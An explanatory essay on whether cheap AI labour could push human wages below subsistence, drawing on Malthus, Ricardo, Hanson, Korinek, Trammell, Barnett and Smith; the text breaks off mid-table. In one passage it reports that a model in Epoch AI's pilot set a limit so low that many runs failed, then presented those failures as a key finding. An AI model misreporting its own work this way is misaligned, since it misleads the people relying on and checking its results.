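# Would AI labour displace humans in long-run economic competition?

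## What would it mean for AI labour to displace humans?

AI labour is the work that AI systems and robots do in place of humans, whether or not anyone owns those systems. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people if it became cheap and plentiful. Raising and training a human takes about two decades, while a company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can run. If humans and AI systems compete for the same jobs, and later perhaps for the same land and energy, humans might keep living well, live well while owning almost none of the total wealth, or lose the means to live. Much of the disagreement depends on a few economic concepts that predate computers.

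### Labour, capital and land

Economists traditionally sort the inputs to production into labour, capital and land. Labour is human work. Capital is equipment, such as looms, lorries and data centres, that people have made to help produce other things. Land is whatever nature supplies, including fields, ores and sunlight. Machines are a reproducible factor, meaning that people can make more of them. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that nobody can expand its supply. Energy also becomes a fixed factor once a civilisation captures all that it can reach.

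An input's earnings depend on its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a farm harvests 90 tonnes of grain with nine workers and 96 with ten. The tenth worker's marginal product is six tonnes, which sets the wage for all ten in a competitive market. A farmer who paid seven tonnes would lose one on the last hire, while one who paid five would lose workers to a neighbour offering five and a half. Wages total 60 tonnes, and the remaining 36 go to the landowner as rent, the income from owning a fixed factor. Across a whole country, the labour share is the fraction of income that pays for human work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital.

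That rule doesn't depend on what workers need. Every worker has an upkeep cost, which is the resources it takes to keep the worker going and eventually to provide a replacement. For humans, the older term is subsistence. A worker's marginal product can be far above upkeep cost, as it is for most people in rich countries, but the market doesn't guarantee this. Marginal product also falls as more workers share the same land, so an eleventh worker adds less than the tenth did.

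AI labour fits awkwardly into this scheme because it does the work of labour, but firms build, buy and depreciate it as they do capital. In effect, it is labour that has become a reproducible factor, and its supply can grow much faster than the human population.

### Malthus's population mechanism

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus described how the number of workers responds to the wage. When wages are above upkeep cost, couples marry earlier and more of their children survive, so the population grows. More people then work the same land, which lowers the marginal product of labour and with it the wage. Population growth stops when the wage has fallen to upkeep cost. If the population overshoots, hunger, disease and later marriage reduce it. It settles where an ordinary worker earns just enough to live and raise a replacement. Economists call such a long-run resting point a steady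 state.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose L workers in a valley with fixed land grow 100√L tonnes of grain a year. The marginal product of labour, which sets the wage, is then 50/√L. If each worker needs one tonne a year for upkeep, the population settles at 2,500, and workers and landowners each get half of a 5,000-tonne harvest. Then a better plough doubles the harvest for any given number of workers. The wage rises to two tonnes, and the population grows until there are 10,000 workers and the wage is back to its original one tonne. By then the harvest has quadrupled to 20,000 tonnes, and the rent has quadrupled from 2,500 tonnes to 10,000.

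This roughly describes how ordinary people lived for most of recorded history. Rich countries escaped the pattern during and after the Industrial Revolution, because both parts of the mechanism stopped working. Land limited production less once there were machines, and steadily improving technology raised the marginal product of labour faster than population growth lowered it. Families also began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so income above upkeep cost no longer led to more people. Human workers became the scarce input, which investors could not simply order more of, and living standards rose to roughly twenty times their earlier level.

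Cheap AI labour could undo part of that escape without any change in human birth rates. A firm has reason to add an AI worker whenever that worker earns more than it costs, so investment would expand the workforce as births do in Malthus's first step. AI workers would multiply until the wage fell to their own upkeep cost rather than a human's.

### What one more worker costs

How fast AI labour could displace humans depends on what it takes to add a worker of each kind. *Here's how much it costs to raise a child in every state* (Bowser, 2026) reports an estimate by the loan marketplace LendingTree that raising a child through age 18 in the United States costs $303,418. The estimate covers rent, food, infant day care, clothing, transport and health insurance, less tax relief. It leaves out college, public schooling and the parents' own time, so a trained adult costs a good deal more. At that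 rate, a million additional workers would cost their parents about $303 billion and take at least eighteen years to arrive. Each would also have to learn their skills from the beginning, as every new surgeon does.

An AI developer pays for a model's learning once. Training, the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, produces a file that anyone who has it can copy. Using data up to July 2026 from the research institute Epoch AI, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Developing a model costs far more because, as Denain and Wu explain, the final run follows many experiments, data generation and models that the company never releases. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the development cost of leading models to staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6%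 to energy.

If F is the cost of developing a model, N the number of copies and c the cost of running one copy, then each copy costs F/N + c. A deliberately high estimate of F is the entire computing bill of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. That bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and it presumably includes the cost of serving Anthropic's customers. The table gives F/N, with $500 million standing in for the cost of a large training run.

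| What the money pays for | Per worker, 1 million workers | Per worker, 100 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| One training run ($500 million) | $500 | $5 |
| A year of Anthropic's computing ($40 billion) | $40,000 | $400 |
| Raising humans in the United States | $303,418 | $303,418 |

With enough copies, then, nearly all of the cost is c, the hardware and electricity that the operator pays for with each copy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of a single chip at tens of thousands of dollars. Loading a trained model onto a working machine can take minutes, but building the machine takes far longer, so the supply of chips limits how fast AI labour can multiply.

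Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that limit. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component holding back chip production, to work out how many chips could be made from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the resulting range for the strongest models as 33 to 171 million agents at a time. Because agents work through nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate them with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees; the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would allow about 1.9 billion agents on the same hardware. These figures count hours of work and are little guide to its quality. Slow data-centre construction could delay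 the agents, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand for them.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The most advanced model gets more expensive to develop each year, but this falling price matters more to a person whose job needs only a fixed level of ability.

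### How much human work AI can do in late 2026

A cheap AI copy competes with a human only if it can do the job. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the hours a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the humans it tested, whom *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, describes as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

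METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's tasks are also self-contained, unlike most jobs, so a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. Models also do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

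Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, using its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which Epoch counts as failing the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Epoch still has to employ a person to catch mistakes like this. Basic charts are the exception so far. Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including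 these newer versions, met the employee standard.

All of this concerns work at a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks of that kind, and notes that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. The economic models assume full automation, meaning that AI and robots can produce everything without human labour, which is not yet true in 2026. The assumption still seems worth taking seriously, because if METR's trend held, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months.

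### A smaller share and a smaller living

The claim that AI labour would marginalise humans if it took over most work can mean two different things. Relative marginalisation means that the human share of income or wealth falls towards zero, though human living standards may rise. Absolute marginalisation means that human consumption or the human population falls.

Humans' share of income is a poor guide to whether they are getting richer or poorer, because it can fall to almost nothing in either case. Suppose an economy has 100 units of income, of which 90 go to humans and 10 to AI labour. If human income grows by 2% a year and AI income by 20%, then after fifty years humans have about 242 units and AI labour about 91,000. The human share has fallen from 90% to less than 0.3%, but if the human population has stayed constant, the average person's income is 2.7 times what it was at the start.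 If human income instead shrinks by 2% a year, humans end with about 33 units, little more than a third of what they had, and their share is again below 1%.

Humans with a tiny share of total income can still have more than before, provided total income grows enough. The supply of land doesn't grow with income, so a tiny share of it remains small. If humans need land or something else in fixed supply, and those who receive the rest of the income can outbid them for it, relative marginalisation can become absolute.

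### AI labour as property and as owner

The example left open who receives the 91,000 units. If humans own the AI systems, as they do today, all 91,000 are human income. The human share of the economy stays at 100% however little human work is worth, but the labour share collapses. The people at risk are those who live by their work and own little. How they fare depends largely on whether they could live on income from assets instead.

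If AI systems are owners in their own right, they keep what they earn and spend it on upkeep and more copies of themselves. Humanity as a whole can lose its share only in this case. The economist Anton Korinek takes this possibility seriously. His framework, described in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats humans and machines as parallel kinds of entity that each absorb scarce resources and contribute to the economy.

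Legal ownership does not settle which case applies. Korinek argues that algorithms already determine a growing number of corporate decisions. A company could have human shareholders while AI systems make all its decisions, spend all its profit on more AI systems and never pay a dividend. Its income would legally belong to humans, but no human would ever consume any of it, and in a model of who uses the economy's resources the company would look much like an AI owner.

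## Would cheap AI labour push human wages below the cost of living?

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work, so competition from AI would probably affect them first through their wages, whoever owns the AI systems. Economists have argued about how machines affect wages for two centuries.

### Ricardo's machinery and Samuelson's robot

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, arguing that machines could enrich their owners while harming workers. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell disagreed, because he thought an efficient economy's total output should not fall when someone invents a profitable machine. Samuelson (1988) sided with Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, using the example of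 a robot that "lasts one period and can do exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon, 2019, *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*).

Samuelson kept Ricardo's assumption that the population grows or shrinks with the wage, as Malthus had described. Under that assumption, the robot raises rent and interest, but the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise, so the country's total income falls.

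The valley from the Malthus example shows how this can happen. Its 2,500 workers each need one tonne of grain a year. Together they receive half of the 5,000-tonne harvest, and the landowners receive the other half. Suppose someone invents a robot that does one worker's job for a year and takes 0.9 tonnes of grain to build. Landowners add robots until the last one adds only 0.9 tonnes to the harvest. No human can live on that wage, so about 3,086 robots eventually do all the work. The harvest rises to 5,556 tonnes, but half of it goes on replacing worn-out robots. The landowners keep the other 2,778 tonnes, which is more than the 2,500 they had before. The valley's income has still fallen from 5,000 tonnes to 2,778, not because grain is wasted, but because the workers who earned 2,500 tonnes in wages are gone.

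Birth rates in rich countries no longer rise and fall with wages, so Ricardo's assumption about population fits those countries badly. The later models mostly take the number of humans as given and calculate only what their work would earn.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

Machines have raised wages for most of the time since Ricardo wrote, so any theory that they will eventually lower wages has to explain why they haven't already. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, offers an explanation that depends on how many jobs machines do.

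In his model, every job makes the others more valuable. A computer that does a firm's accounts well makes an hour of the sales team's time worth more. But within a single job, the computer replaces the person. While computers are expensive, they take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and the people in all the other jobs gain. As computers get cheaper they take over more jobs, until an AI worker costs less than the person it could replace. Firms then buy as many AI workers as they want, and the human wage falls about as fast as the price of computers.

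Hanson makes deliberately cautious assumptions, with computer prices halving every two years, technology in general improving by 1% a year, and labour initially accounting for a quarter of output. In his model, world output doubles every 16 years without human-replacing machines. With them, it doubles every 18 months and the wage halves every two years. The number of AI workers grows faster than output, so output per AI worker keeps falling. Hanson notes that human wages could fall below subsistence if machines need less than people do.

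The change could also be quick. In a version of the model with many kinds of job, Hanson assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the scale of difficulty as in one a quarter of the way up. If output per person also grew by 22% a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years. He also assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, so his estimates of speed are less reliable than the order of events, in which wages rise for a long time and then fall.

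Changing one assumption reverses the result for wages. If the owners of capital want some services only from humans, and spend a constant 5% of output on them, human wages grow in line with output, which still doubles every 27 months. People's earnings would then depend on the preferences of capital owners.

### The most a human could earn

Hanson's result rests on a ceiling that holds in any competitive market. No firm will pay a person more than it would pay for an AI worker that does the same job equally well. The yearly cost of that AI worker is

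(r + d + g) × P + e

where P is the price of the hardware, r the interest rate, d the fraction that wears out each year, g the yearly fall in the price of new hardware, and e the cost of energy. The term g is there because a firm that waits a year can buy the same machine for less, so buying today costs it the difference. Hanson's own formula has the interest and the falling price but leaves out wear and energy.

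If the hardware for one AI worker costs $10,000, interest, wear and loss of value as prices fall might add up to 30% of that a year, or $3,000. With another $1,000 for electricity, a human doing the same work could earn at most $4,000 a year. LendingTree estimates that raising an American child costs nearly $17,000 a year, about four times as much. The wage ceiling would be even lower because an AI worker can run day and night. If it does the work of four full-time employees, as Li and Bye's conversion implies, each of them could earn at most $1,000 a year.

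The $4,000 ceiling is based on today's prices for chips and electricity, which AI labour would change. Many people argue that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, thinks this argument is missing a premise. If a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would be worth a great deal, and power companies would charge accordingly. The wage still has to stay below the ceiling, but working out where the ceiling would settle requires a model of the whole economy.

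### When capital keeps pace with AI labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from the simplest such model. Output depends on capital K and on total labour, which is human labour H plus machine labour M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

The production function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Adding one more machine worker while capital stays the same lowers the wage, since more workers share the same equipment. Owners of the equipment gain exactly what the existing workers lose. The machine also produces something, so total output rises. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on the owners' gains could in principle compensate the workers in full.

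For example, suppose output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is total labour. With 100 people and 100 units of capital, output is 100 and each person earns about 0.67. If 700 AI workers join them and capital stays the same, labour grows eightfold and the wage halves to about 0.33. Capital is now scarce relative to labour and earns a higher return, so investors build more of it. Once capital has also grown eightfold, the wage is back to about 0.67.

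In the long run, each person earns the same as before, while output has grown from 100 to 800 and the human share has dropped from two thirds to one twelfth. Humans are therefore marginalised only in relative terms. Trammell compares this to immigration. If a country's population doubles and it then builds enough houses and factories for everybody, there is no particular reason for wages to end up lower.

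The length of the transition could matter a good deal to the people living through it. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a study in which the rest of the capital stock took decades to catch up after a major labour-saving technology arrived. Chip production can grow quickly, but railways, ports and power lines need land, permits and a long time to build.

### When AI workers keep getting cheaper

The wage returned to its old level because the AI worker's price was assumed to stay the same relative to other capital. That assumption is doubtful because hardware prices have fallen for decades.

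Suppose an AI worker costs p units of output to build, a unit of ordinary capital costs one, and both wear out at the same rate. Investors buy whichever pays better, which continues until a unit of output invested in either earns the same return. With the output function K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), a worker's marginal product is always 2K/L times that of a unit of capital. The two returns are therefore equal when 2K/L = p. Substituting this into the formula for the wage gives

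w = (2/3) × (p/2)^(1/3)

If p falls eightfold, the wage halves, because investors put so much money into cheap AI workers that each worker, human or AI, has an eighth as much equipment to work with.

In Hanson's model, the same fall in price would cut the wage by a factor of eight, not two, because the interest rate stays constant. Here, cheap AI workers make all investment more profitable, and the return on it quadruples. An AI worker bought at an eighth of the price but financed at four times the rate costs half as much per year. How much falling hardware prices lower wages therefore depends on what happens to the return on capital, which follows from each model's assumptions.

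*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of this literature, gives the general condition for wages to rise in this kind of economy. Technology in general must improve faster than capital's share of income multiplied by the growth rate of robots' productivity per unit of cost. If the cost of an AI worker halved every two years and capital's share were a third, technology would have to improve by about 12% a year to keep wages steady. Hanson's cautious figure for ordinary progress was 1%. Faster research by AI systems might close that gap, though nobody has shown that it would.

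Their review describes another way for wages to fall, even when people and robots do different kinds of work. In this model, one sector uses only robots, and in the other people work with equipment. When the robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector, and people are left with worse equipment. If capital's share in the human sector is a third, an eightfold improvement in the robots cuts the wage by nearly two thirds. At that share, the wage rises only if the human sector improves more than half as fast as the robot sector.

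All of this assumes that AI labour is either a perfect replacement for human labour or a rival for its equipment. If people remain even slightly complementary to machines, and there is only one kind of capital, wages can rise as machines multiply. One of Trammell's examples has output equal to (√K + √L)², with technology held constant. Machines could produce any amount in this economy without people. With one unit of labour and one of capital, the wage is 2. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage is 101, though labour's share of output has fallen from 50% to about 1%. The wage rises because a worker adds more to output when there are more machines to complement.

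### When land is fixed

Wages fare worse if production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the exponents in the output function are 0.2 for land, 0.3 for capital and 0.5 for labour. If capital and labour both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls to about a quarter of its original level (1,000^(0.3 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25), while output and land rent each rise about 250-fold. Productivity would have to quadruple to keep the wage where it was.

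Korinek and Stiglitz also conclude, without choosing exponents, that human wages fall and the owners of the fixed factor collect the gains. They add that workers can lose even if production needs no land, because people need somewhere to live. Rich owners could outbid workers for homes near city centres, leaving workers with long commutes on an unchanged wage.

The size of this effect depends heavily on land's share of output, and 0.2 may be too high. Trammell and Korinek put the current share of natural resources below 5%, and note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If land's share stayed at 0.05, the thousandfold expansion would lower the wage by about 29%. But if machines can't do without land or energy, the owners of those resources would receive a growing share of output as machines multiplied.

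Trammell sorts these outcomes by how easily AI labour replaces people and by how much output rises when labour and capital both double. The table shows how a very large stock of machines would affect human wages if the technology that helps human workers stayed the same.

| When labour and capital both double | AI labour replaces people perfectly | People still complement machines a little |
|---|---|---|
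| Output less than doubles | Wage falls | Could go either way |
| Output doubles | Could go either way | Wage rises |
| Output more than doubles | Wage rises | Wage rises |

The wage reliably falls in only one of the six cases, but that case seems the most likely in the very long run if AI can eventually do everything people do and the supply of land and energy is finite. For an economy near today's size, Trammell thinks it reasonable to assume that output doubles, because natural resources still account for so little of it.

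### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that AI labour could push human wages below the cost of living. He expected that AI workers could multiply much faster than physical infrastructure, which would lower wages. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But he also expected AI researchers to speed up invention, which could keep wages stable or rising for many years.

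Barnett doesn't think invention can hold wages up indefinitely, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Even 1% growth a year, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers to the same land and energy would lower every worker's marginal product, and wages with it. Wages would fall until they reached the cost of maintaining an AI worker, which Barnett thinks could be far lower than the cost of supporting a human.

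At the time, Barnett put the chance that human wages would crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are his personal guesses, not results from a model, and he took into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to deal with people. The guesses concern only wages, and he was broadly optimistic about human welfare because people might live on investments, public support or charity instead.

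The argument about physical limits is hard to dispute, but it is little help in predicting dates. An economy could stay far from those limits for centuries, and the 2045 figure depends mostly on whether infrastructure lags behind AI labour in the meantime. The outcome in Korinek and Stiglitz's model likewise depends on whether capital keeps pace with machine labour.

Wages below subsistence might also never appear in the statistics. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that employers gain nothing from workers who can't afford to eat, because they can't stay productive. Unless the state covers part of their living costs, people whose marginal product falls below subsistence would more likely be unemployed than very badly paid.

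### A proof that wages rise

Caselli and Manning (2017) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robot Arithmetic*. They prove that new technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. It also raises the average wage if the prices of investment goods, such as machines, don't rise relative to those of consumer goods. In most data, these relative prices are falling. If workers can move freely between occupations, they all gain.

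The proof is short when there is one kind of good and one kind of worker. With constant returns to scale and competitive markets, payments to workers and to capital add up to the whole of output, so total wages equal output minus the cost of capital. A better technology raises output. Investors then add capital, but each new unit earns only the going rate of return, which just covers its cost. If the interest rate hasn't changed, workers therefore receive the whole gain. With output equal to A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, a 10% improvement in the technology level A eventually raises the wage by about 15%.

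The result depends on human labour being the only input that nobody can produce more of. Workers collect the gains from technology for the same reason that landowners collected them in Malthus's valley. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that if production needs another scarce input, such as a rare mineral for robots, its owners may get the gains instead. A rise in the interest rate could also lower wages, though they saw no clear reason why technology would cause one. But in the example where the return on investment quadruples, cheaper AI workers do raise the interest rate.

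They also consider the case of robots that are identical to people, and conclude that their method isn't suited to it. Labour would no longer be a fixed factor, and in their steady state the economy reaches total abundance, with both wages and prices falling to zero. We would need a different model to work out how an economy would get there and what people would earn on the way. Their theorem is therefore good evidence about technologies that leave human work scarce, including most automation so far and perhaps most AI in 2026. It does not contradict Hanson or Barnett, who are writing about what happens once human work is no longer scarce.

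### The tasks that machines can't do

In the transition between those two conditions, AI does many tasks but not all of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this transition by splitting work into very small tasks that require different amounts of computation. In the model, machines become able to do more complex tasks as technology improves. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so a shortage in one limits how much the others can contribute to production.

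Automation initially helps workers in this model. Machines do plenty of the automated tasks, so the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and people move into them at good wages. Once automation passes a certain point, there are too many people for the tasks that are left. Some have to go back to tasks that machines also do, and the wage drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

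That point can come well before full automation. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, it comes when machines can do about 91% of all tasks. In one illustration with that ratio, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Rising wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

Saving matters too, because new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

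| Path of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with some always left | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, with a long tail of human tasks left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

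Output grows by about 2% a year on the first path, and by 18% a year after full automation. The last path suggests that a crash in wages needn't be permanent, although wages take nine years to recover. With the paper's parameter values, wages can rise indefinitely as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain.

A shortage of a fixed factor such as minerals can make wages fall even if some tasks always remain beyond the machines, because it stops investors from building enough capital to keep labour scarce. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% share of output, wages on their slowest automation path peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

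How far wages would fall is much less certain. Korinek and Suh fitted their equations to today's economy and then calculated the wage under full automation. Trammell calls this calculation misguided because it changes one parameter, the ease of replacing people with machines, while holding another constant. Holding a different parameter constant would be just as reasonable and could give an arbitrarily different wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the original choice, and Trammell and Korinek's joint review makes the same criticism. The model still shows that people stop earning a premium for being scarce, but it doesn't determine whether their remaining wage would cover the cost of living.

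Society could also decide to keep some tasks human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. Korinek has also suggested childcare, sport, the arts and the oversight of AI systems. This has the same weakness as Hanson's case of services that only humans can provide, because it depends on people with money continuing to want a human even when the human costs far more than a machine.

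### Comparative advantage

A popular objection is that people would keep well-paid work even if AI became better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications in 2026 as Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone does best by specialising in the work that requires them to give up the least. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one to free up time for deals.

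In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor provides the appointment.

The principle is correct, but the doctor's pay depends on the gigaflop being worth $2,000 in another use. Suppose chipmakers build so much computing power that the best remaining use for another gigaflop is worth only $10. A clinic can then provide the $1,000 appointment for $10. If five of the doctor's appointments do as much good as one of the AI's, she can charge at most $2 for each. She is still better off taking the $2 than refusing it, which is all that comparative advantage guarantees. Barnett makes this objection, arguing that both sides can gain from trade even when the wage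 is too low to buy food. Being better off than without trade also offers little protection to a person with no land, who can't fall back on growing their own food.

Smith argues that computing power won't become too cheap to matter. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of everything, so the value of the next-best use of a chip keeps rising. This is close to Trammell's point about the kilowatt-hour, and it is sound as long as nothing essential to people runs short. Smith accepts that such a shortage is possible. His argument depends on AI being limited by something people don't need. Computing power fits that description, but energy and land don't. If owners can turn more energy into more AI, he writes, they might bid the price of energy so high that people can't afford fuel or food.

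With that concession, Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about how long chips will stay scarce. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that something other than energy is limiting production. That is clearly true in 2026, when a shortage of memory chips limits how many AI agents the world can run. But firms can make more chips, and high prices encourage them to build more factories. Smith now favours legal limits on data centres' use of land and energy, which suggests that he doesn't expect comparative advantage to protect human wages by itself.

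### What happened to horses

Something similar has already happened to horses. Better carriages and roads at first made them more useful, just as computers did with office workers. Then motor vehicles took over hauling, and the American horse population fell steeply.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things but, as Smith explains, their upkeep cost too much. Feed had become cheaper, but a working horse also needed a stable on valuable city land and hours of human care. Once a lorry could do the same hauling for less, the horse's marginal product fell below the cost of its upkeep. Its owner could save money by sending it to slaughter and not breeding another.

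The comparison with horses isn't exact. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has risen and fallen since then without approaching zero, because some people still want them. Those horses, much like a human in a nostalgic job, depend on other people's tastes.

A horse also had no income apart from its work, so it lived only as long as an owner chose to pay for its upkeep. People can own shares, draw pensions and vote for parties that promise to support them, and a wage below the cost of upkeep need not ruin someone who has another income. At the $4,000 ceiling, a person whose upkeep costs $17,000 a year would need $13,000 from other sources.

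## What happens when humans and AI labour compete for the same land and energy?

If human and machine populations both rise and fall with their earnings, as Malthus assumed for workers, machines could in some cases replace people altogether. Whether they do depends more on who owns the land than on wages.

### One model for humans and machines

Economics textbooks describe people as agents who consume, and machines as objects in which firms invest. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) treats the two in parallel in a formal model. Both supply labour, and both grow or shrink in number depending on how many resources they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, Korinek (2018) imagines a visitor from another galaxy who can't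 tell whether people control their phones or the phones control them, and who would probably conclude that two kinds of moderately intelligent organism were living in symbiosis.

In the simplest version, the economy produces a single good:

Y = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − a)

Y is output and T is the fixed supply of land or energy. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are how much work each human and each machine does. If Ah is 1 and Am is 4, a machine does the work of four people. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent.

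Each class also has an upkeep cost, the amount per member that keeps its numbers constant (sh for humans and sm for machines). *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) adds that an entity doesn't have to be conscious to absorb resources.

In the model, the second class can be any group that produces more per unit of upkeep than ordinary people do, not just robots. Korinek suggests it could be technology companies that accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control, or rich people who have enhanced their bodies and minds. Korinek and Stiglitz think enhanced humans could get so far ahead of everyone else that economists could treat them as a separate species.

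### The exclusion rule

Suppose that neither class owns any land, and that landowners outside the model collect the rent and spend it elsewhere. Humans and machines then live on wages alone. If E is the total amount of effective labour, Ah × Lh + Am × Lm, the wages are

human wage = (1 − a) × Ah × (T/E)^a

machine wage = (1 − a) × Am × (T/E)^a

The human population is steady when the human wage equals sh, which means that (1 − a) × (T/E)^a equals sh/Ah. The number of machines is steady when the same expression equals sm/Am. The two classes can therefore coexist only if sh/Ah equals sm/Am. If the ratios differ, the class with more output per unit of upkeep, A/s, keeps growing after the other has stopped. Its growth raises E, which lowers both wages, and the other class dies out.

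For example, let a = 1/2, T = Ah = sh = sm = 1, and Am = 4. Humans living on wages alone settle at a population of 0.25 (in arbitrary units), each earning the 1 unit of output they need. The first machine earns 4 and needs only 1, so machines multiply until their wage falls to 1. By then a human earns 0.25, a quarter of what they need.

A ratio of four is plausible, since the earlier yearly figures for an American child ($17,000) and an AI worker ($4,000) differ by about that factor. Samuelson's robot outcompeted the valley's workers with a much smaller advantage.

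A machine can outcompete a person without being better at the job, because the outcome depends on the ratio of output to upkeep, A/s. A machine that does half a person's work on a tenth of a person's upkeep has five times the output per unit of upkeep. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that technology makes AI labour both more productive and cheaper to reproduce, since computing power per dollar has roughly doubled every two years. The biology that turns food and housing into more humans has hardly changed. If A keeps rising and s keeps falling for machines, and neither improves for people, machines eventually overtake people from any starting point.

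### When humans own the land

The rule assumes that nobody in either class receives rent. If humans own all the land, the result is very different.

Without machines, a population of 1 then produces 1 unit of output, which is just enough for its upkeep. Half of each person's income is a wage and half is rent. When machines with Am = 4 become available, landowners add them until an extra machine produces only enough to cover its own upkeep. This happens when effective labour reaches 4 and output reaches 2. There are now 0.67 machines, which need 0.67 units for upkeep, and the remaining 1.33 units support 1.33 humans, a third more than without machines. The human wage is again only a quarter of upkeep, but rent covers the other three quarters.

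Korinek calls this the human maximum, because the land cannot support more people. The machine maximum is the opposite extreme, where machines own all the land. In the example, it has 4 machines, 4 units of output and no humans. What Korinek calls the Malthusian frontier runs between the two extremes. It is the set of steady states in which neither class could be larger without the other being smaller. In a market economy, each point on it corresponds to a division of the land. The table gives the example's results for machines that do the work of four people and of sixteen.

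| Human share of the land | Humans (Am = 4) | Machines (Am = 4) | Human wage (Am = 4) | Humans (Am = 16) | Human wage (Am = 16) |
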